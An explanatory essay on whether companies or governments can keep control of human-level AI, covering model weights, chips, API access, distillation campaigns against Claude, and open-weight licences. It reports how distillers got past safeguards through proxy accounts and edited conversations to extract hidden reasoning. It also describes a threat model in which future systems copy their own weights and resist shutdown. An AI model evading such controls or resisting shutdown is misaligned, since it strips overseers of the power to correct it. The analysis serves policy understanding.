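# Whether Firms or States Can Keep Control of Human-Level Artificial Minds

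## What there is to control: models, chips and access

Control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the power to decide who may use it, on what terms, and whether anyone else may have one like it. In late 2026 a few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold that power over the most capable systems, and governments hold some power over the companies. It is unclear whether companies or governments can keep their power over systems that think about as well as people.

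### What "human-level" means

A human-level system is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious or how it works. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like thinking, which uses processes comparable to ours, from human-level thinking, which only has to reach comparable results.

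The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means roughly the same thing, and people disagree about where it begins. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither offered a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. More evidence may not settle the disagreement. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early model in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

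Part of the trouble is that the label combines two measures, level and breadth of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), shows that these are independent by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, and that human ability is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks.

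This seems right as a point about theory, but it matters less for a question about control, which needs only a rough, fixed standard. One definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among others, is a system able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Two people might disagree by years about when a system first met that standard and still agree about how long the ability would then stay with its owner.

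The best systems of late 2026 have passed human level in some fields and fall short of it in others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical command-line tasks.

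### How a model is made, copied and run

An AI model is much like a book of exact recipes that a restaurant chain has spent years refining by tasting each dish, changing a quantity slightly and trying again. The quantities correspond to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

During training, a program repeatedly makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and slightly adjusts its weights. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or a piece of work. Compute is the amount of calculation done in either stage, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). AI chips are processors built for these calculations, and most of them sit in data centres.

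Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running the trained model at a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top downloadable models come to about a terabyte, small enough to copy onto a portable hard drive.

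Running a trained model, known as inference, is cheap for one user but expensive at scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends in and $40 per million that the model returns. A million tokens is the text of several novels. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the compute needed for inference depends on the model's size and how many copies run at once. It estimates that most AI compute already goes to inference, although a training run needs far more than any single answer.

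Nobody can yet read a model's weights and see why the model works. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that even fully published models can't easily be analyzed the way ordinary program code can. But whoever obtains the weights can use the model without understanding it. They can also train it a little further to remove its safeguards, so a developer can't count on those safeguards surviving publication.

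### Five places to shut someone out

The outermost barrier is the API, a connection through which customers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. Most customers of the leading companies use models this way and never hold the weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and only rents out access, and open-weight if anyone may download the weights. The owner of a closed model can decide what access each customer gets. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for instance, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sells Fable to everybody, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and makes organisations apply for Mythos. Customers can still copy some of a closed model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

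An owner who hands over a model's weights can still restrict their use through a licence, but because the copy is on someone else's computer, the owner has to sue to enforce the licence. Licences for open-weight models are often fairly permissive, though Bateman and colleagues observe that many do not meet the standard for open-source software, which has to allow nearly any use.

Governments can also act earlier, by requiring permission or notice before a company builds or publishes a model. These rules commonly apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

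A developer can keep a model's weights file secret and still allow some access by releasing the model in stages, giving vetted researchers special access, or publishing documentation without the weights. Publishing the weights themselves, however, "causes irreversible proliferation", according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

That leaves the chips, without which someone who has the weights cannot run the model. Very few firms can make the best chips. They are also the only one of the five that is a physical object, so a seller can refuse to ship them and an inspector can count them.

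Losing the weights file weakens the other barriers more than any other failure. Anyone with a copy can run the model without connecting to the developer's servers, a ban on publishing comes too late for that model, and a licence restrains only people who fear being sued. Control over chips still works after a leak, at least while the model needs chips that are hard to get.

### Who controls whom

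"Keeping control" can describe four different relations, and success in one says little about the rest.

In the everyday case, a company controls its customers and holds off its rivals. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is an example.

A state can control access to a model through the company that runs it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic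 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Access ended quickly because the models were closed. If people had already downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have switched off their copies.

States also try to control other states. Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Even a government that fully controls its own companies has no control over a model trained abroad, and Barnett argues that any country that holds back will therefore want proof that its rivals are holding back too.

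The last relation is between people and the system itself, which they may fail to control. Barnett describes future systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. If people lose control of such a system, it may pass to nobody, whereas in the other three relations the control that one party loses passes to another person, company or state.

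### The frontier and a fixed level

Pilz and colleagues offer a small model of why a company can stay ahead for ever and still lose exclusive hold of everything it invents. Write *i* for the dollars that a developer spends on training compute. Hardware turns dollars into operations, *f_h(i)*, and algorithms turn operations into performance, so that

performance = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve from year to year. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance that a fixed budget can buy also rises, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2021, $1,000 would therefore have paid for 200 such training runs, or for one attempt at training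 a better model.

The performance effect helps all developers, but the richest have more to spend, so they tend to reach each new ability first. The access effect then spreads that ability to everyone else. Because human level is a fixed level of ability while the frontier moves, OpenAI may be able to keep its lead but not to keep human-level systems to itself.

Which of the two matters more depends on the use. A lead stops being worth much when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and no one gains by having the best one. In a contest with one winner, such as trading or a lawsuit, whoever has a slightly better model may take most of the reward, and a human-level system in every office would do little to protect their rivals.

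### One copy and a million copies

A second distinction separates control over whether a copy exists outside its owner's hands from control over how many copies can run.

Control over a model's weights is all or nothing. Ordinary training already spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since even a developer who had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Control over how many copies are running is a matter of degree. That number depends on chips and electricity, so a government or a chip supplier can repeatedly lower it and let it rise. Similarly, Bateman and colleagues argue that open weights would do little to broaden access to AI's benefits if the models were expensive to run.

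So a state could lose all control over whether such models exist and still have a good deal of control over how many copies run. How much that helps depends on the danger. Replacing a country's office workers would take an enormous number of copies, but a single copy might be enough to give usable help with a weapon. Barnett worries particularly about models that can do AI research, because a modest number of them might find ways to make the next model cheaper to train.

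### Two expectations

Those who think lasting control is feasible start from the hardware. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone who has them can share them and still keep them. They consider compute easier to control because developing a leading model, or serving one to millions of people, takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw enough power to be noticed. Outsiders can detect those chips, measure what they can do and deny them to a buyer, so a government that watches the chips can see who is building what and step in. The researchers do not promise that this will last, and they list better algorithms, better hardware and small specialised models among the limits.

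Matuschak's *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard* (2023) calls exclusive control by a few organisations an "unstable equilibrium" because someone will defect or slip, training keeps getting cheaper, intruders break into valuable computer systems fairly routinely, and the big laboratories have many former employees. Barnett thinks governments can still keep control if they act soon, by tracking chips and limiting some kinds of research, but that each year of delay makes this harder and several of the losses are nearly impossible to reverse. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks, governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

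Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, names the two outlooks "Big Compute" and "Proliferation". Both sides accept that chips are the best available means of control, and that this control weakens as training needs less compute. Much of their disagreement is about how fast that will happen. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow end of that range, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only ten of the same chips in a little over eight years. At the fast end, it would take a little over two years to reach that point.

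## Renting access instead of handing over the model

Until training becomes that cheap, most people who want a frontier model have to rent one. The owner can decide whether to serve each customer and each request, but loses that control once it publishes the weights.

### What the owner can do at each step

A developer who wants to build a bookkeeping program on top of Claude must first open an account, and Anthropic can refuse immediately because of the developer's location. It offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its systems can also require proof of identity when an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country such as Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

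The developer's program then sends each request with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic can use the key to identify which account to bill, but not the person making the request. One group of extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Classifiers (programs trained to sort acceptable requests from suspect ones) can check a request before or while the model answers. The owner can then refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, or quietly give a worse answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that Anthropic did the last two with Claude Fable. It sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to Claude Opus, a less capable model, and told the customer about the switch. When a request would have helped someone develop a frontier language model, Fable gave a worse answer and the customer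 wasn't told. The essay objects that nobody can draw a clear line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, so honest researchers should expect the filter to catch more than Anthropic intends.

Current models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the owner can show the customer the full trace, a summary or nothing. The owner can also keep logs, which help detect some abuse that is visible only across many exchanges. A China-based app studio ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic says each exchange looked like ordinary role play, so no single one revealed the deception.

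The owner sets prices and usage limits and can change them. As a last resort, it can close a customer's account or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12.

All of this depends on the owner knowing who the customer is. One account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. In about an hour, one of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to research orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concluded from such cases that filters can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to sell them to vetted users.

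### Mythos for the few, Fable for the many

Anthropic had already done this in cybersecurity. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Rather than sell it to the public, Anthropic gave access to selected partners, about fifty organisations according to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

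The restriction also left a private company to decide which countries could use the model. Fox knew of no company or government from Europe or any other "middle power" among the partners. Germany's federal office for information security warned about what this meant for European sovereignty. Fox wrote that open-weight models usually catch up with the frontier within months, but that one to two years seemed more realistic in this case.

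In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic ended the exclusive period itself by putting Claude Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards. It kept Mythos 5 for customers it had vetted. One plausible reason for the general release is money. Fox points out that a company can't profit from a model if it spends more than $1 billion on training and then holds the model back.

The restriction on Mythos itself has lasted longer, at seven months across several versions. In September neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5 was open to the general public, and in November organisations still had to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil either of the two earlier models. It might have missed one, but attempts are much easier to detect among a short list of known customers than among millions of strangers.

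### How a competitor copies a model it can only rent

A company that sells public access to a model lets strangers query it, and some of them work for competitors. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* compares distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a famous rival's dish hundreds of times until the recipe becomes clear. In the same way, a distiller trains a separate model (the student) to give answers similar to those of the model it copies (the teacher), without ever seeing the teacher's weights.

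In the simplest version, the distiller sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad replies and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, the same way the teacher was trained. A second version uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude as a grader and also had it write harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics.

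Distillers most want reasoning traces, because these show a student model how to reach the answer to a hard problem, which the answer alone does not. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. OpenAI found much the same when it trained students on coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

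Distillers most often target coding, tool use, and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Reasoning ability also transfers to subjects beyond those a distiller asks about. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either.

A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards, because refusals are a separate product of training and a distiller has no reason to collect them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the same warning and adds that the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much compute it has to train on them. A distiller with few chips can't reach the frontier just by collecting outputs. More data isn't always better, either. Interconnects'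 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and calls distillation of this kind "fundamentally a research problem".

### The campaigns against Claude

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model in secret and against the terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report described much larger campaigns.

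| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
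| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. Some of the rise may come from better detection. The count is also a rough measure, because an exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming session, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

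These companies got around the ban on Chinese customers through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards and resell the access. Closing accounts does little to stop these services. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors so it could learn from Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

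Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, according to Anthropic. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, who probably worked for the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's model was analysing surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu, but the footage went to an American company. A firm might do this because it thinks Claude's answers are better than its own model's, or because it is short of chips. Either way, Moonshot and DeepSeek still depended on the company whose product they were copying.

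### The defences and what they cost

A model's answers are less useful to distillers without its reasoning, so the newest defences focus on protecting the reasoning. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to the customer's program, which returns the encrypted block with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to reveal the block's contents by editing the earlier part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't. On most of the models it covers, this rule applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it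 again, so a banned distiller can't reuse the collected reasoning from a new account.

Anthropic has also added a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. Users who keep trying get lower usage limits and, since September 24, have to pay for certain requests that the classifier blocks. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

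Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the company's own estimate that its new defences cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as "10 to 100 times lower", counted in reasoning tokens. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds two admissions by the company: it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new defences together, and it does not know how long the improvement will last. The second seems more important, since one distiller in the September report tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

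OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Many programs rewrite earlier parts of a conversation for innocent reasons, such as shortening it or changing the tools the model can use, and their developers now have to rework those programs. They can tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but the model then answers without it, and Anthropic warns that this can use many more tokens. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, but a developer who sends a million requests through it could still have several hundred wrongly blocked and be billed for them.

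O'Shei's more serious objection is that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because a trace is often the first sign that an AI agent working alone has stopped following instructions. Without the trace, the customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something. A company that hides traces to control its customers more tightly may therefore leave them with less control over the system they are running.

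The defences cost Anthropic money too, because distillers are paying customers. According to 许, the company gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. At the list price of Fable 5.2, a trillion tokens would bring in between $8 million and $40 million, depending on the mix of input and output, though the distillers mostly used Opus models, which are priced separately. A less careful supplier would have good reason to sell to distillers without checking what they were doing.

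### Does distillation keep rivals close?

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Its May paper, *2028*, argued that they remain close to American laboratories because of talent, loopholes in chip export controls and distillation. If the United States dealt with the loopholes and distillation, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to the paper.

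There is decent evidence that the copying happens. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that distillers value what they get. Still, most of this evidence comes from the accusers, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it.

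How much the copying helps is far less clear. Interconnects calls the quantity of exchanges "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because it is hard to turn Claude's outputs into a better model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they introduce new restrictions. The experiment with Opus 4.8 does not answer this, because it compares full traces with summaries. The difference of 8.6 percentage points shows only how much the part that Anthropic now hides adds. Measuring the effect of distillation as a whole would also require the score of the same student trained without any help from Claude, and a way to convert points on a coding test into months.

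Besides distilling Claude, Alibaba's engineers used it to help build their infrastructure for developing models and work on new model designs. Ordinary customers use a good programming assistant in the same way. If this kind of use speeds up a rival's research, blocking access to reasoning traces will not slow that research down much.

Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It sells the product that distillers copy, and it has long supported export controls that hold back the same competitors. Its February post argued that people mistake Chinese progress for a sign that the controls have failed, when much of that progress comes from copying. That may be true, but the argument serves Anthropic's interests, since any good Chinese model can then count as evidence of theft and a reason for tighter controls. Fortune (2026) set the accusation beside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with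 book authors over the use of their work. However, Anthropic has also turned away paying customers, which it would not need to do if it only wanted a talking point.

The October defences are a partial test of whether distillation is a main reason Chinese laboratories stay close. If it is, cutting what they can harvest from Claude by 90 percent or more should lengthen their lag over the next generation or two of models. A longer lag would be fairly good evidence for Anthropic's view, but an unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, because the distillers still have the exchanges they collected earlier in the year and can harvest from other companies' models. On present evidence, distillation probably shortens the lag somewhat, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

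Distillation mostly helps followers, because a developer has to build the teacher model and sell access to it before anyone can copy it. Distillation can therefore spread a fixed level of ability without Anthropic losing its lead. Closing the copiers' accounts afterwards does not reverse the spread, because the student model's weights are already on someone else's computers.

Courts may not help much either. Sokhansanj explains in a commentary republished by LawAI that trade secret law protects only information its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and a model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. A company would have a better case against a distiller that used masses of false accounts to learn more than a normal customer could.

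### Customers with somewhere else to go

Zhipu's campaign before the release of its GLM 5.3 model shows the limits of one supplier's safeguards. Its researchers wanted training data on cybersecurity and began with Fable, the strongest model they could access, but eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, they then got their data from the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which they chose because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. By 许's account, Anthropic accepts that its own safeguards are not enough and has urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, since distillers will otherwise switch to a less protected model.

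Ordinary customers can switch too. A refusal, a higher price or a ban works only if nobody else sells something as good. In April 2026, a European bank that wanted a model like Mythos Preview to search its own software for flaws could get one only from Anthropic, so Anthropic's choice of partners was final. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, most of its customers could continue their work with a model from OpenAI or Google. Those companies can also refuse customers, and the US government can give them orders, but it can't use such orders to control an equally capable model that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

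## Licence terms on models that users hold themselves

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can limit their use only through a licence that it has to enforce in court. To sue, it must first notice that someone has broken the terms and find out who did.

### What the licences allow

Most of these licences forbid very little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, so a business can download it, train away its safeguards and sell the result without telling DeepSeek.

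Moonshot AI started from the same text and has since added restrictions. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it added a paragraph requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB still classifies that version, listed as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, as permissive. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 a year later, it kept the display rule and added a condition for companies that rent out access to language models (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions, however large the company.

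The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, and owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement with Moonshot before it sells any access to K3.

Other developers impose different restrictions. An earlier licence from MiniMax requires anyone who distributes a model derived from its own to start the new model's name with "MiniMax". The company banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model, then replaced the ban with a $20 million revenue threshold for M3. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to the model from companies based in the European Union. Some licences forbid specific uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson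 and Lemley, 2024) mentions OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbids using a model to give medical advice.

Limits like these conflict with the open-source definition, which bars discrimination against persons, groups or fields of work (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). The limits can also be hard to interpret. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether K2's display rule applies to someone who only uses Kimi to clean a dataset and then trains a different model on it. The rule covers products that the model "is used for", and Moonshot kept that phrase in the K3 licence.

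If a cloud company breaks these terms, Moonshot can sue it. The cloud company's own customers usually have no agreement with Moonshot, so the cloud company has to pass the terms on. Databricks, for instance, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing ones. If a user harms someone with the model, that person generally can't sue under the licence, because it is between the developer and the user.

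### Whether anyone owns the weights

A software licence normally depends on copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, and the owner gives permission on certain conditions, so anyone who ignores the conditions is copying illegally. The owner can enforce the conditions even against people who never read them, but only if copyright covers the work, and it may not cover model weights.

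Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, give two reasons to think that copyright doesn't protect model weights. First, American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the training data and the method, no person picks the individual weights. The US Copyright Office has compared writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Second, copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, however someone writes them down, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

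Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although no human writes it, so a developer could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original version of the weights. A developer would also have difficulty claiming the weights as a compilation of its training data, because AI companies took most of that data from other people and tell authors in court that their models hardly ever contain copies of the authors' works. Copyright probably protects the small program that runs a model, but users can run the weights with a different program.

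This reasoning seems strong, but no court has settled the matter. If it is right, the conditions in a licence like K3's would be mostly unenforceable against people who never agreed to them, because nobody needs Moonshot's permission to copy something that Moonshot doesn't own.

### Contracts, secrets and unfair competition

If copyright doesn't protect a model, its developer can still argue that the user made a contract. To download Llama from Meta's official page, a user must click to accept the terms, and US courts usually treat that as agreement. But a contract binds only the people who made it. Users regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has made no contract with the developer.

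Even someone who clicked to accept a licence may have a defence, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. American courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies to contracts. Many follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, and enforce nearly any contract, because a contract claim requires an agreement and a copyright claim does not. The federal appeals court in New York takes a stricter view. In 2022 it ruled that Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics owned by others, could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions.

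Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models closely resembles Genius's claim and would probably fail in that court. They think courts are more likely to enforce promises to pay and bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, because these concern something other than copying. The terms that matter most for safety may therefore be easier to defend in court than terms that protect a developer from competition, as long as the developer can find someone who agreed to them.

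Trade secret law can apply to people who never agreed to any terms. If an employee steals the weights of a closed model and sells them, the owner can generally sue the buyer too, provided the buyer knew or should have known about the theft. The law doesn't protect weights that the developer has published, because they are no longer secret. Stolen weights can also lose protection once enough people have posted them.

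Chinese courts have protected a model in another way, through unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' faces into cartoon characters, and a company called Yiruike launched a similar filter in its own app, B612. The judges found the two models' structure and internal data nearly identical, and Yiruike could not show any substantial difference. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the court refused Douyin copyright protection but held that Yiruike had competed unfairly by using a model in which Douyin had invested heavily. The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) calls this the first Chinese case to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. The country's highest court later put the case on a list meant to guide other judges, according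 to the National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

The ruling didn't depend on a contract between the two companies, which makes it more useful to developers than anything American courts have clearly offered. But it was based on harm to competition between businesses, so it would be hard to apply to a student running a model at home. Yiruike also had no licence to rely on, unlike someone who downloads an open-weight model.

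### Enforcement in practice

The quickest remedy is a takedown notice. Under US law, a copyright owner can tell a website that a user has posted a copy without permission, and the site avoids liability by removing it promptly. The user can object, and the site can then restore the file unless the owner sues. Meta sent such notices in March 2023, after the weights of its first Llama model had spread beyond approved researchers. It eventually gave up because copies kept appearing and some recipients contested the notices. To go further, Meta would have had to argue in court that it held a copyright in the weights.

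As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone over forbidden uses, though there had been obvious opportunities. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, prohibit harassment and exploitation, yet many people had used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, not the developer, sued websites offering such images. Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies also hold back because they train their own models on other people's websites, often against those websites' terms, and a court that enforced such terms strictly could do them more harm than good.

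Large companies are easier to hold to a licence, and a dispute with one may never reach a court. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a popular AI programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found out within hours by intercepting the program's traffic, which contained the original model's name. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised possible violations of its licence, since Cursor earned enough for the display rule to apply. Moonshot then said publicly that Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company, and a founder of Cursor admitted that it should have named Kimi from the start.

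Public embarrassment settled the matter, but only because Cursor had made a mistake. VentureBeat notes that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception. If Composer 2 had also blocked it, Moonshot might not have had any proof.

A private person who runs a model offline leaves even less evidence. The program sends nothing to the developer, and there is no public product to examine. The developer doesn't know this person has the weights, so it has nobody to sue, however good its legal case.

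### What copy protection achieved

Software companies, film studios and record labels had the same problem, but their legal position was much stronger because nobody doubted that they owned their products.

Some software registers a hardware identifier when the buyer first starts it, and afterwards runs only on that machine. This stops casual sharing between colleagues, but the check is part of a program on the user's computer, so a skilled user can remove it and pass on the altered copy. A check like this would be even easier to avoid with a model, because the weights are numbers that the user can load into a program without the check. A developer could encrypt the weights, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and its owner can try to copy them then unless the hardware prevents it.

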